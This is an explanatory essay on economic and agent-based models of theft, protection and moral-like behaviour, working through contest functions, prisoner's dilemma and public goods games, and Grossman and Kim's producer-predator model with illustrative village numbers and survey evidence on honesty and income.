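# How moral-like behaviour emerges among simple artificial agents that trade off protection, security and resource gain

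## What these models contain and what counts as moral-like behaviour

Economists and computer scientists study honesty and theft by building small artificial societies. Some consist only of equations. Others are agent-based simulations, computer models in which many agents follow rules and researchers watch what the whole society does. In a model village, for example, each villager can use her day to farm, steal what someone else has grown, or spend part of it building a fence.

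Each of these choices changes the value of the others. More farmers produce more grain to steal. As the number of thieves grows, a farmer keeps less of her harvest, so a fence becomes worth building, and once enough fences are up, stealing yields little. Neighbours' defences matter too. Grossman and Kim (2002), in *Is A Moral Disposition Rewarded?*, point out that high walls around the houses next door can make an unwalled house the easier target.

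Farming is production, and an agent that creates resources is a producer (some writers say peasant). Stealing is predation, and an agent that lives by it is a predator (also commonly called a bandit or thief). Protection is whatever an agent spends to reduce what predators can take. Besides fences, Grossman and Kim count locks, hired guards, a police force, working in an inconvenient but safe place, and producing things that are hard to carry off. Security is the share of its resources that an agent can expect to keep. Gain is what it has left after production, theft and spending on protection.

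Security and gain are easy to confuse, but a simple calculation can distinguish them. Economists often model the conflict between defending and raiding with a contest function, which gives each side's chance of winning. In the simplest version used in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025), a side that spends a against a rival's b wins with probability a / (a + b). This probability can also be read as the share of the harvest a farmer keeps. Suppose she has twelve hours, each hour in the field yields one sack of grain, and a thief spends three hours raiding her.

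With no fence, she grows twelve sacks and loses them all. With three hours of fencing, she grows nine and keeps half, or 4.5 sacks. With nine hours, her security rises to 75%, but she grows only three sacks and keeps 2.25. Her best choice is about 3.7 hours, which leaves her roughly 4.6 sacks of a possible twelve. The thief takes about half of the missing grain, and the rest is never grown because she spent that time fencing.

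The thief gets about 3.7 sacks for three hours' work, more than the three he could have grown in that time. If the farmer spent five hours building a fence, he would get only 2.6 and would do better by farming. But she would end up with slightly less than the most she could get, so she has no self-interested reason to build it.

### Theft as an occupation

Skaperdas and Vaidya criticise standard economic models for assuming, usually without mentioning it, that enforcement of property rights is perfect and costless, when stealing and defending use up real resources. Hirshleifer, in *The Dark Side of the Force*, describes production and predation as two ways of making a living, each with its own techniques. Production increases total wealth, while predation redistributes it and wastes some in the struggle. The prospect of predation also affects people who never steal, because whether they plant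 a crop depends partly on whether they can protect it.

The idea that theft is a choice of occupation owes much to the economist Gary Becker. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. On this view, criminals have the same basic motivation as everybody else, but "their benefits and costs differ". Becker put property crime in the United States in 1965 at almost $4 billion, and private spending on alarms, guards and similar protection at about $2 billion, excluding precautions such as taking a taxi or moving to the suburbs.

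Theft has a social cost even though the thief gains what the victim loses, because it uses labour and capital that could have gone into making something. Becker argued that if theft is a competitive trade, the value of the stolen goods is a fair estimate of this cost, since it will roughly match the value of the time, equipment and risk that thieves put in. Usher (1987), in *Theft as a Paradigm for Departures from Efficiency*, divided the social cost into four parts: the thief's labour, the victim's defensive labour, goods destroyed during the theft, and deadweight loss, which is the value of production and exchange that never happen because people expect to be robbed.

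Real firms also bear these costs. Besley and Mueller (2018), in *Predation, Protection, and Productivity*, combined a simple model with World Bank surveys of firms in 144 countries. They estimated that output falls substantially when firms move labour from production to protection.

When a model treats theft as just another job, honesty is no longer the default and needs an explanation. *Do Rational Agents Steal?*, a Utah State University thesis, illustrates this with two agents who can produce, trade or steal. They steal under most of the model's settings and trade only under a narrow range of them. Agents in such a model might be honest because fences are good, punishment is likely, or so many thieves are already at work that little is left to take.

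Winoto (2002), in *An Agent-Based Simulation on the Market for Offenses*, concedes that many real criminals don't calculate like this, but argues that the assumption may suit software agents better, since their programmers build them to maximise rewards.

### Equal gains and selection

Suppose every villager is free to change jobs. People will leave farming for theft as long as thieves gain more than farmers, and go back when thieves gain less. They stop switching at an equal-gains equilibrium, a mix of roles in which no role yields more than another, so no one has a reason to switch.

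The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes the version of the Hawk-Dove game that the biologists Maynard Smith and Price analysed in 1973. Two individuals compete for a resource worth V. A Hawk fights until it is injured or the other backs down, and a Dove retreats as soon as the other attacks. When two Hawks fight, the loser suffers an injury that subtracts C from its gain. Two Doves share the resource equally. Hawks and Doves have the same average gain when the fraction of Hawks is V/C. If V = 4 and C = 8, this happens when half the population are Hawks. A Hawk then averages −2 against other Hawks and 4 against Doves, while a Dove gets 0 against Hawks and 2 against other Doves, so both average 1 overall. Nobody gains by switching, yet everybody would get 2 if they all played Dove.

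The balance between crime and honest work can also be unstable. Winoto simulated 2,000 agents, half of whom would steal if it paid, with a fixed police budget that could punish about 100 offenders per period. With 166 offenders, the chance of punishment is about 60%, and stealing pays about as well as honest work for the agent at the margin. One more thief lowers everyone's risk of punishment, which draws in others, while one fewer has the opposite effect. When Winoto started the simulation at this balance point and let agents know the true risk, some runs ended with very little crime and others with nearly every potential offender stealing. Not knowing the true risk helped keep the crime rate between these extremes. It stayed there when nine in ten potential offenders guessed at the risk, within a fairly narrow range, and the initial punishment rate was between 43% and 74%.

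In many models, successful strategies become more common from one generation to the next without agents choosing between them. The usual rule for this is the replicator dynamics. In its step-by-step form, a strategy's next share of the population is its present share multiplied by its payoff and divided by the average payoff. For example, a strategy with 20% of the population that earns 6 when the average is 5 will have 24% in the next generation.

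The same dynamics can arise without births and deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a result by Schlag in which each player compares itself with a randomly chosen other and copies a better earner with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. However, players can't copy a strategy that nobody uses. Theft would therefore never appear in a village of imitators that starts without thieves, however weak the fences, but it would appear among calculating agents who know that theft is an option.

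### Two games about cooperation

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. For example, two neighbouring farmers, A and B, can each raid the other's field at night. Each cell in the table below gives A's gain, then B's, in made-up units.

| | B leaves A's field alone | B raids A's field |
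|---|---|---|
| **A leaves B's field alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A raids B's field** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stays home, A gets 5 by raiding and 3 by staying home. If B raids, A gets 1 by raiding and 0 by staying home. Raiding is better for A either way, and the same goes for B, so both raid and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by staying home. Honest trade has this structure too. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Bill and Rose each prefer the colour of the other's cap and would both gain from a swap, but each does better by keeping their own cap whatever the other does.

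Under the replicator dynamics, in a large population that mixes at random, even a few defectors eventually drive out the cooperators. Cooperators can survive when players meet only their neighbours, as Nowak and May found by placing players on a grid. Defecting was still the better move in any single encounter at both levels of temptation they tried. When the temptation was mild (a payoff of 1.2 for defecting against a cooperator and 1.1 for mutual cooperation), cooperators and defectors coexisted. When the payoff for defecting against a cooperator was 2.8, defection took over in a few generations.

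The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In *Freedom to choose between public resources promotes cooperation*, each of n players contributes either an amount c or nothing. The pot grows by a factor r, smaller than n, and everybody gets an equal share, including those who gave nothing. A night watch is similar because it guards the whole village, including people who don't take a turn. Suppose four villagers have 10 coins each and the pot doubles. If all four pay in their coins, each ends with 20. If one keeps hers, she ends with 25 and the other three end with 15 each.

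A payoff-maximising player would therefore contribute nothing, but *Action Being Character* reports that people in experiments contribute between 40% and 60% on average when they may give any fraction of what they have. The game is relevant to villages of thieves and farmers because protection is often a shared good. In *Protection and social order* (2006), a simulation of peasants and bandits, peasants can guard their output alone or together, and either way guarding interferes with their ability to create wealth.

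### Roles, dispositions and what emerges

An agent may change its role, or way of living, whenever another would leave it better off, but its disposition is a fixed trait that limits what it will do. Grossman and Kim define a person with a moral disposition as one who does not lie, cheat or steal, however large the gain. A person with an amoral disposition will do these things if, and only if, the gain is large enough. So an amoral villager surrounded by good fences may farm honestly her whole life, and an observer could not tell her from a neighbour who would never steal.

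The boundary is less sharp than these definitions suggest, because a disposition can be written as a large term in a payoff calculation. In the version of Becker's rule that Winoto uses, an agent's expected payoff from crime is (1 − p) × U1 + p × U2, where p is the chance of conviction, U1 the return if it gets away with the crime and U2 the return if it doesn't. The agent offends when this payoff exceeds its legal income plus a term for its distaste for crime. If the distaste is large enough, the agent will not steal even when there is no penalty.

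Moral-like behaviour is conduct that looks moral from outside, such as leaving other people's grain alone, sharing food or defending a neighbour. The term makes no assumption about motives or understanding, so it covers the amoral farmer behind her fence as well as the neighbour who would never steal. Whether such conduct deserves to be called morality is a separate dispute.

Researchers also say that this behaviour "emerges", which can mean either that agents switch roles or that strategies spread by selection. Komosinski and Żok (2020), in *Morality, protection, security and gain*, let agents move between a moral and an immoral role to raise their own gains, and look for the mix of roles at which the gains are equal. Strategies spread by selection in a simulated market for protection from the model library of CoMSES, a network for sharing computational models. Each agent there lives for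 one period and dies without descendants if its payoff falls below a survival threshold. In both cases the modeller defines the honest option beforehand, and only the number of agents that take it emerges.

In the more ambitious sense, behaviour emerges when agents act in a way that no rule specifies. The classic case outside morality is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling moved coins on graph paper according to simple preferences about neighbours, and segregated districts formed even though no rule called for them and the individuals were fairly tolerant. The village equivalent would be farmers who end up guarding each other's fields under rules that cover only walking, harvesting and hitting. A researcher who claims this has to check everything the agents started with, because a single line of code telling them to help others would mean that guarding was among the behaviours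 they were given.

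## Agents that switch between moral and immoral roles

Komosinski and Żok reduce the village of farmers and thieves to equations with four parameters: morality, protection and two efficiencies. Their agents can switch between a moral and an immoral role.

An agent stays in the moral role only as long as it benefits from doing so. By Grossman and Kim's definitions, such an agent has an amoral disposition, no matter how honestly it behaves.

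Komosinski and Żok first analysed the equations to find the conditions for a stable equal-gains equilibrium. They then built a multi-agent simulation to check the dynamics for all values of morality and protection, and to find any departures from the theory.

The smaller model below uses made-up numbers to illustrate this kind of analysis. Its equations are not Komosinski and Żok's.

### Where the switching stops

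In a hypothetical village of 100 people, a share x are predators and the rest are producers. Each producer grows one sack of grain a season. All producers have fences of the same quality, g, which is between 0 and 1. A producer keeps g/(g + x) of her harvest, so better fences raise her share and more predators lower it. The predators split the rest equally. For now, fences require no resources.

With g = 0.5, the gains in sacks are:

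| Predators | Producers | Gain of each producer | Gain of each predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0.71 | 1.14 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70 | 30 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

When 20 villagers steal, each thief gets more than a whole harvest, so farmers have good reason to start stealing. When 70 steal, too many thieves share the takings from too few fields, and a thief would do better by farming. When 50 steal, thieves and farmers get the same amount.

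If a share x of the villagers are predators, each producer earns g/(g + x) sacks and loses x/(g + x). Producers make up 1 − x of the villagers, so there are (1 − x) × x/(g + x) sacks of loot per villager. Dividing this by x gives each predator (1 − x)/(g + x) sacks. The two gains have the same denominator, so in general they are equal when g = 1 − x, or x = 1 − g.

With fewer predators than this, 1 − x is larger than g and theft yields more than farming, while with more predators farming yields more. The mix is stable because people switch to whichever yields more, which reverses any departure from it. Here an extra thief leaves the others with less to steal and one more person to share it with, whereas in Winoto's simulation each extra thief made stealing safer for the others.

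At this equilibrium, a producer keeps a share g of her harvest, so her security equals g. With any other mix of roles, her security differs from g.

Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, describes crime similarly, with equal net returns in equilibrium after allowing for risk and the cost of special equipment. A professional criminal might move from area to area like a salesman, has to choose between a few large crimes and many small ones, and counts time in prison as unemployment. The thieves in the illustration run no such risks. If they did, theft would have to bring in more than farming before anyone took it up, and the village would have fewer thieves.

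### From equations to simulated villagers

The equations have a stable balance between farming and theft, where switching would stop, but the villagers may never reach it. Suppose that each season they all switch at once to whichever role would have left a newcomer with more the season before. If 20 of them start as thieves, the 80 farmers turn to theft too, and nobody grows anything. A lone farmer would then have kept a third of a sack rather than nothing, so everybody goes back to farming. A lone thief could then have taken nearly two sacks, so they all turn to theft again. The village alternates between all theft and all farming forever. If only a few people switch each season, it settles close to half and half.

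A small village can also settle into a state where gains are unequal. In a village of ten with g = 0.5, thieves and farmers each gain 0.50 sacks when five people steal. But a thief who turns to farming leaves only four thieves, so he keeps 0.56 sacks and is better off switching. The four remaining thieves now get 0.67 each, more than any farmer, but no farmer joins them because a fifth thief would bring the gain back down to 0.50. In a village of thousands, one person's choice hardly changes the proportion of thieves, so the gap almost disappears.

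Equations that treat the population as a continuous quantity leave out both effects, so simulation is a useful check on them. Winoto also started from theory, Fender's 1999 model of crime, and simulated it to obtain more detailed properties of the equilibrium. The simulated market for protection in the CoMSES library treats average payoffs as equal once they are within a tolerance of each other.

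### The price of complete security

Now suppose that each producer gives up a fraction kg of her output for a fence, where k is the fraction needed for complete security. She has 1 − kg sacks left and, at the equal-gains equilibrium, keeps a share g of them. Predators gain the same amount, so everybody in the village ends up with g(1 − kg) sacks.

| Protection (g) | Predators | Gain per villager if k = 0.8 | Gain per villager if k = 0.4 |
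|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.20 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.625 | 37.5% | 0.3125 | 0.469 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.30 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.20 | 0.60 |

When a fence that stops all theft takes four fifths of a farmer's harvest (k = 0.8), the best level of protection is 0.625, which leaves more than a third of the village living by theft. Complete security leaves everybody with only 0.2 sacks, no better than in a village where three people in four are thieves. Farmers can't cut back on their fences once the thieves have gone, because the thieves would come back.

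Tolerating some theft can leave a village with more in total because the remaining farmers spend less on fences. If every fence in a completely secure village becomes 1% worse, one villager takes up stealing, and the village loses the 0.2 sacks he would have had left after paying for his own fence. The other 99 farmers save 0.008 sacks each, or about 0.8 in total, which is more than the village loses. Allowing some theft increases the total whenever complete security costs more than half of output (k above 0.5). At k = 0.4 it doesn't, and the best policy is to prevent all theft, which leaves everybody with 0.6 sacks.

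The cost in this example rises at a constant rate. The last gaps in a fence are probably the most expensive to close, which would strengthen the case for leaving some of them open.

In the village with cheap fences, every farmer is honest, but none of them values honesty, and any of them would steal if the fences came down. Where fences are expensive, five villagers in eight still live honestly at the best level of protection, but they are no better as people than the other three. The first village is more honest because its fences are cheaper, not because its farmers have higher moral standards.

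Becker asked how many offences a society should permit. His answer was the number that minimises the total loss from crime, policing and punishment, which the Encyclopedia of Law and Economics describes as an optimal amount of crime. Stigler's reason for stopping short of complete enforcement is also its cost. With enough policemen, a state could identify almost every speeding driver, but it would normally spend much less on policing than that would require. These arguments are about public enforcement, but the villagers face the same trade-off when they build their own fences.

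The village loses far more because of theft than the thieves take. At the best level of protection, when fences require a lot of resources, thieves take about 12 sacks a season. If nobody ever stole, the village could grow and enjoy 100 sacks. Instead it ends up with 31, because fences use up another 31 and almost 38 are never grown, since the people who would have grown them are out stealing.

Becker originally approximated the loss from theft by the market value of the stolen goods, which here would give 12 sacks instead of 69. He later wrote that he should have added what potential victims spend on protecting themselves, which raises the figure to about 43. This is still too low because a thief's time is worth more to the village than to him. By stealing he gives up the 0.31 sacks that a farmer takes home, while the village loses the whole sack he would have grown.

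The figures in the table include grain held by thieves, just as Becker subtracts offenders' gains from the harm they cause. Stigler objects to counting such gains, and asks what evidence there is that society values the satisfaction someone gets from murder, rape or arson.

If the village counts only the grain that producers keep, the best level of protection with expensive fences rises from 0.625 to about 0.83, and the share of thieves falls to about 17%. Producers keep 23 sacks in total, compared with 20 under complete security. Stigler's objection therefore justifies much more protection at this price, but not enough to end theft. Complete security would be best by this standard only if it cost two thirds of output or less.

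The state can raise the expected penalty for a crime without hiring more police by increasing the fine. A thief with a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine, for example, faces an expected penalty of $100. But Stigler argues that penalties also have to discourage people from committing worse crimes than they otherwise would. If a thief loses a hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. The state could also catch more of the guilty by being less careful about whom it charges, but it would then convict more innocent people, which is a harm in itself and makes honesty less worthwhile.

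### Adding a conscience

Morality in the village can be represented by the share m of the takings that a predator forfeits. For example, a thief might be too ashamed to eat all of his loot and let some of it rot. His gain is then (1 − m)(1 − x)/(g + x), before allowing for the cost of fences, which lowers both roles' gains in the same proportion. Setting this equal to a producer's gain gives x = 1 − g/(1 − m).

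When g = 0.5 and thieves forfeit nothing (m = 0), half the village steals. If thieves forfeit a fifth of their takings, their number falls by a quarter, to 37.5% of the village. If they forfeit half, nobody steals.

Conscience also reduces the protection needed to stop theft. Theft stops once g reaches 1 − m, so villagers who would waste half of what they stole need only half as much protection as villagers with no conscience. When fences use up a lot of resources, these villagers each end up with 0.6 sacks, three times what villagers with no conscience get under complete security. With a weaker conscience (m = 0.2), villagers do best with about 15% of them still stealing. Ending theft altogether is the best policy only when m is about 0.28 or higher.

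In the equation, however, m means only that thieves gain less than their victims lose, and "morality" is the modeller's interpretation of why. Losing some of the loot on the way home would have the same effect. So would having a constable confiscate it half the time, if thieves care only about their average takings.

The result also depends on all the villagers having the same conscience. Suppose instead that 40 of the 100 villagers would never steal and the other 60 have no scruples. With g = 0.5 and m = 0, there are still 50 thieves, all from the unscrupulous 60. An honest villager who refuses to steal leaves an opening for someone else, so the number of thieves falls only when more than half the village refuses. A mild reluctance shared by everyone (m = 0.2) reduces theft more than complete honesty in 40 villagers.

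*The Role of Moral Values in the Economic Analysis of Crime* (Garoupa, 1997) also combines moral values with a choice between producing and preying on others. In this model, the role of law enforcement depends on the value of social norms and on the kind of equilibrium the economy has. If there is a single stable mix of producers and predators, a government can choose the enforcement policy that maximises welfare at that mix. Choosing the best g for the village is a simple version of this problem.

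The villagers can change their occupation but not their conscience. Gouri Suresh and Studtmann let agents choose their morality. In one of their models, agents playing a prisoner's dilemma choose between empathy and selfishness, and can mix the two to settle on a degree of morality. The villagers' fences are also fixed, since every producer has the same g and none of them chose it. A producer who could choose g would have no reason to pick the level that is best for the village.

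## Producers who guard their income against predators

Grossman and Kim's model lets every producer decide how much to spend on guarding, which the villagers so far could not do. It also replaces the villagers' shared conscience with a mix of moral people, who never steal, and amoral people, who steal if it leaves them better off. Grossman and Kim ask which kind ends up richer.

An amoral person is free to farm honestly, so if both kinds farmed equally well, moral people could at best draw level. Grossman and Kim therefore assume that moral people earn more as producers, for whatever reason, and work out when this advantage makes up for never stealing. The model has these ingredients:

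- A is the number of amoral people per moral person.
- R is the number of predators per producer. Moral people always produce, so R can't exceed A.
- ym and ya are the gross incomes of a moral and an amoral producer, and ym is larger.
- G, the guarding ratio, is what a producer spends on guarding divided by the income he has left to guard.
- θ (theta) measures how effective predators are at taking what producers have.

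Grossman and Kim distinguish predation from crime. They class drug dealing and illegal gambling as production, whatever harm these activities do to others.

### How much guarding is worth paying for

After paying for guarding, a producer expects to keep this share of what remains:

p = 1 / (1 + θR/G)

When there is one predator per producer and θ and G both equal 1, the producer keeps half his income. The formula is equivalent to G / (G + θR). This is the contest function a / (a + b), where a is the producer's guarding (G) and b is the predators weighted by their effectiveness (θR).

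Guarding also uses up income. A producer with gross income y has y / (1 + G) left to guard, so he ends up consuming

y × 1/(1 + G) × G/(G + θR) = y / (1 + θR + G + θR/G)

He can't change θR, so his best choice is the G that makes G + θR/G as small as possible. The first term is the burden of guarding and the second the burden of theft. Multiplied together they always give θR, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. So G = θR/G, which gives

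G = √(θR)

Moral and amoral producers choose the same ratio, because y only scales the result. If the number of predators per producer quadruples, the guarding ratio doubles. At the best ratio, p also equals 1/(1 + G), so a producer who spends a third of his income on guarding loses a third of the rest to predators.

### Producing or preying

In a hypothetical village of 80 moral and 20 amoral people, A = 0.25. Each season, a moral farmer there grows 1.2 sacks of grain and an amoral farmer grows one.

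Suppose first that θ = 1 and all 20 amoral people steal. Then R = 0.25 and G = 0.5. The 80 farmers grow 96 sacks, spend 32 on guarding, and lose a third of the remaining 64 to theft. Each farmer keeps 0.53 sacks, while each thief gets 1.07, exactly twice as much. A thief who went back to farming would get only 0.44, so none does.

If thieves are one sixteenth as effective (θ = 0.0625) and all 20 steal, each would get about 0.47 sacks, while an amoral farmer would get 0.79. Some thieves therefore switch to farming, which leaves the rest with fewer rivals and weaker guarding to overcome. The switching stops when R is about 0.086, with 8 thieves and 12 amoral farmers each consuming about 0.87 sacks. Moral farmers consume 1.04, or 1.2 times as much. They spend about 7% of their income on guarding and keep 93% of the rest.

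Theft and farming pay an amoral person equally when

R = θ × (average gross income of producers / ya)²

The average producer earns at least ya, so R must be at least θ before any amoral person prefers farming. In effect, θ sets how many thieves a village can support before theft stops being the better job. The first village could support at least one thief per farmer, and its 20 amoral people among 100 were too few to reach that limit.

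The same parameter decides who is richer. When all amoral people steal, there are A thieves for each moral person, and what the thieves take is √(θA) times what the farmers keep. Dividing by A gives each thief √(θ/A) times a moral person's consumption. Turned round:

moral consumption / predator consumption = √(A/θ)

This is above 1 only if A is larger than θ. When some amoral people farm, A must already be larger than θ, and moral people are richer by the ratio ym/ya. Grossman and Kim's main result is that, in both cases, moral people end up richer if and only if A is larger than θ.

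There is also a narrow range of A in which every amoral person steals even though moral people are better off. With θ = 1 and the incomes used here, that range is between 1 and 1.44. A thief can't become as well off as a moral person by switching to farming, because he would grow only one sack instead of 1.2.

### The more thieves, the poorer each thief

Moral people do better when there are more amoral people around, which seems odd. In the table, θ stays at 1 and only the make-up of the village changes.

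| Amoral villagers out of 100 | Thieves | Share of income spent on guarding | Moral person's consumption | Amoral person's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 33% | 0.53 | 1.07 |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 60 | 59 | 54% | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 80 | 54 | 52% | 0.28 | 0.23 |

When the number of amoral villagers rises from 20 to 50, a moral person's consumption falls by about half and an amoral person's by more than two thirds. More thieves compete for the output of fewer farmers, and the farmers guard a larger part of it. Moral people gain only relative to amoral people, and were much better off when thieves were few and rich.

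As the number of amoral villagers rises from 60 to 80, moral people gain a little. Newcomers grow less grain than the moral farmers they replace, so the average farm is less worth robbing and five fewer people steal. This gain appears only after most of the damage has happened.

The size of the moral advantage matters less than one might expect. In the village with 20 thieves, doubling a moral farmer's harvest to 2.4 sacks would raise her consumption to 1.07 and a thief's to 2.13. She would still consume half as much as the thief, because he lives on what she harvests.

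When moral people are much more productive than amoral people, a village can get stuck with all its amoral people stealing. Grossman and Kim show in their appendix that for some values the same village has three equilibria. Suppose that θ = 1 and a village of 160 has ten moral people who each grow four sacks and 150 amoral people who could each grow one. If all 150 steal, any one of them would get slightly less by switching to farming, so they all keep stealing. If two switched together, farming would yield slightly more than theft, and others would follow until about 122 were still stealing. Everybody would then consume about three times as much as before.

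### Guarding alone

In these examples, producers take the number of thieves as given and guard only their own income, so theft never disappears. If there were no thieves, each producer would stop guarding, and somebody would start to steal.

In the second village, if every farmer could commit to spending just over 6.8% of her income on guarding, theft would pay less than farming even for the first thief. Moral people would then consume 1.12 sacks instead of 1.04, and amoral people 0.93 instead of 0.87. Farmers already spend about that much on guarding, but each finds it worthwhile only because there are eight thieves, who take a share of what she has left.

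In the first village, deterrence would take 54% of everybody's income. Moral people would still gain slightly, from 0.53 to 0.56 sacks, but amoral people would lose more than half of what they have. Grossman's *Producers and Predators* (1998) finds that the number of predators and the total cost of predation depend on whether people decide about guarding individually or together.

Whether producers guard their income collectively or individually can also affect views on schooling. *Human Capital and Predation* (Grossman and Kim, 1998) treats people with few productive resources as the potential predators. When producers guard collectively, the well endowed favour an educational policy that makes deterrence possible or reduces the resources it requires. When producers guard individually, the well endowed prefer a more elitist policy, which reduces the number of poorly endowed people without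 educating the rest any better.

The basic model also omits the way one farmer's fence makes her neighbours easier targets. Grossman and Kim note that, if this effect were included, each producer would spend more on guarding at any given number of predators. Some of that extra spending only shifts theft from one producer to another. *Economic Origins of the Sicilian Mafia* (Pavlov and Sardell, 2021) describes a model by Bandiera in which the same effect on neighbours leads every rational landlord to buy protection.

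### Does honesty make people more productive?

When A exceeds θ, a moral farmer is richer than a thief, so she would choose farming even if she had no objection to stealing. Her refusal to steal changes what she does only when A is below θ, and then it makes her poorer. When moral people are richer than thieves in this model, it is therefore because they are productive. The rich farmers in the second village, for example, would behave the same way if they were skilled but not moral.

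Grossman and Kim mention related models, including Usher's, in which everybody is amoral and some people steal only because they have poor productive opportunities. Their own result is an argument for morality only if the moral disposition itself causes the higher income. They suggest three ways this could happen. Moral people may behave as if they were more foresighted and so build up more skills. They may find work less burdensome and do more of it. The explanation Grossman and Kim consider most plausible is that people who can't judge the quality of goods in advance may prefer to buy from somebody who won't cheat them.

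The last explanation draws on the economist Robert Frank's 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*. Frank argues that emotions are commitment devices, according to the summary in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012). Guilt can stop a person from cheating even when she calculates that she would gain by it. She loses those gains, but if others can tell that guilt restrains her, they will offer her work and deals that they wouldn't offer to a calculating person.

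In *Ruthless self interest is not a good business strategy*, Frank illustrates the argument with a lost envelope containing $10,000 in cash and marked with its owner's name and address. Most people say that if the envelope were theirs, they can think of someone outside the family, usually an old friend, who would certainly return it to them. They can't have learned this from what the friend did with other lost envelopes, because a friend who had kept the money would never have told them. Frank concludes that people believe they can judge character, and that if they are right, an honest person can prosper in jobs that require trust.

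The outcome then depends on how well people can recognise honesty. If an amoral trader can pass for a moral one, customers will offer both the same terms. That removes this source of the gap between ym and ya, and without a gap moral people can't do better than amoral ones.

Laboratory tests with strangers give this part of the argument little support. For *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions* (2024), Schniter and Shields filmed students for a few seconds before they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, then paid an online panel to guess what each had done. Some raters saw the video, some a still photograph, some only the player's gender, and some only an identification number. Guesses beat chance when raters had any information beyond the number. But raters who saw a face did no better than those who knew only the gender, and video was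 no better than a photograph. The raters may have been applying general beliefs about men and women rather than detecting anything about the particular person.

Conversation doesn't seem to help people spot defectors much either. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had students who didn't know each other talk in groups of three, then play an unannounced prisoner's dilemma. The students couldn't reliably guess who would defect. Only outsiders who watched a recording without knowing about the game came close to beating chance. Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano (2024), in *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced*, studied still images and found that facial cues play only a limited and nuanced role in signalling cooperativeness.

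Frank's example is about an old friend, though, and none of these experiments tests what people learn about each other over twenty years. People may well gain from being trusted by those who know them, but this is a weaker basis for assuming that a moral person earns more from everyone she deals with.

### What income surveys show

Slemrod and Katuscak (2002), in *Do Trust and Trustworthiness Pay Off?*, examined whether trusting and trustworthy people have higher household incomes. They used a survey from the early 1990s covering 18 countries, and measured trustworthiness by whether people thought lying in their own interest could be justified. After allowing for education, age and gender, the most trustworthy people had household incomes about 10.5% lower than the least trustworthy. Trusting others was associated with an income about 7% higher.

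The penalty for trustworthiness was largest in countries where few people trusted each other, such as Brazil. It became a reward where more than about 48% of people said that most others can be trusted, which was the case only in Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States. Slemrod and Katuscak suggest that a country could get stuck in a state where neither trust nor trustworthiness is in most people's interest.

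This pattern fits poorly with Grossman and Kim's formula, in which moral people do relatively better as amoral people become more common. One possible reason is that the formula holds ym fixed. If honest people earn more because others trust them, that advantage should shrink in a society where nobody trusts anybody. Another is that θ may differ between countries. A high-trust country may also have good courts and police, which would make predators less effective and could put A above θ even with few amoral people. The survey can't separate these explanations.

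It also measures honesty poorly. A habitual liar has an incentive to tell an interviewer that lying is never justified, and Slemrod and Katuscak cite an experiment in which answers to questions about trustworthiness did not predict trustworthy behaviour.

More encouragingly, Kosse and Tincani (2020), in *Prosociality predicts labor market success around the world*, found that among about 80,000 people in 76 countries, those who scored one standard deviation higher on prosociality had about 8% more household income on average. The score combined altruism, trust and willingness to return favours, measured with questions that predict behaviour in experiments with real money. The link was positive in most countries but negative in Canada and Pakistan, and it was no stronger in countries with a high average score.

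However, generosity isn't the same as refusing to steal, and a person could score well on this scale and still cheat on her taxes. *Greater income and financial well-being are associated with higher prosocial preferences* treats wealth as a possible influence on generosity, and reports that people in richer households give, volunteer and help strangers more but trust others less. Kosse and Tincani don't claim that either causes the other. Their result is compatible with ym being larger than ya, but it isn't evidence that honesty causes the difference.

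### When dispositions change over generations

In Grossman and Kim's 2002 model, whether a person is moral or amoral is fixed. Their earlier paper, *Predators, Moral Decay, and Moral Revivals* (2000), examines how the ratio of amoral to moral people changes from one generation to the next. Grossman and Kim later explained that the earlier paper assumes moral and amoral producers have the same income, so a moral disposition can't make anyone richer. A moral revival in the 2000 model must therefore have some cause other than higher consumption.

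They propose combining that evolutionary analysis with the productive advantage of the 2002 model. Adding replicator dynamics to the 2002 equations, so that whichever disposition leaves people richer becomes more common, gives a simple illustration of what that advantage could do. It doesn't reproduce the mechanism of the 2000 paper.

If θ = 1 and 20 of 100 people start out amoral, thieves initially consume twice as much as farmers. A therefore doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 in one generation, and the number of amoral people rises to 33, then 41, then 46, before levelling off at 50. This moral decay happens because thieves do well when most people are honest farmers.

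If the village starts with 80 amoral people, their number falls instead. Moral people are 1.2 times as rich as amoral people, and after eight generations about 52 amoral people remain. There are so many thieves that theft yields too little to compete with honesty. Without the productive advantage, the number of amoral people still rises from 20 to 50, but a village that starts with 80 stays at 80 because everyone consumes the same amount.

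With the moral advantage, the village always ends up where A equals θ. At θ = 1, half the villagers are thieves and each villager consumes 0.30 sacks, a quarter of what a village of moral people could have. At θ = 0.0625, about 6% are thieves and each villager consumes about 1.06 sacks. A larger moral advantage would raise consumption in both cases but wouldn't reduce the number of thieves.

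## Peasants, bandits and shared protection

A farmer who builds her own fence pays for all of it and gets all of the benefit. Ten farmers with adjoining fields could instead share a night watch or build one wall around all their fields, which takes far less stone per farm than separate walls. Economists call such shared protection a club good because members enjoy it together and can exclude outsiders.

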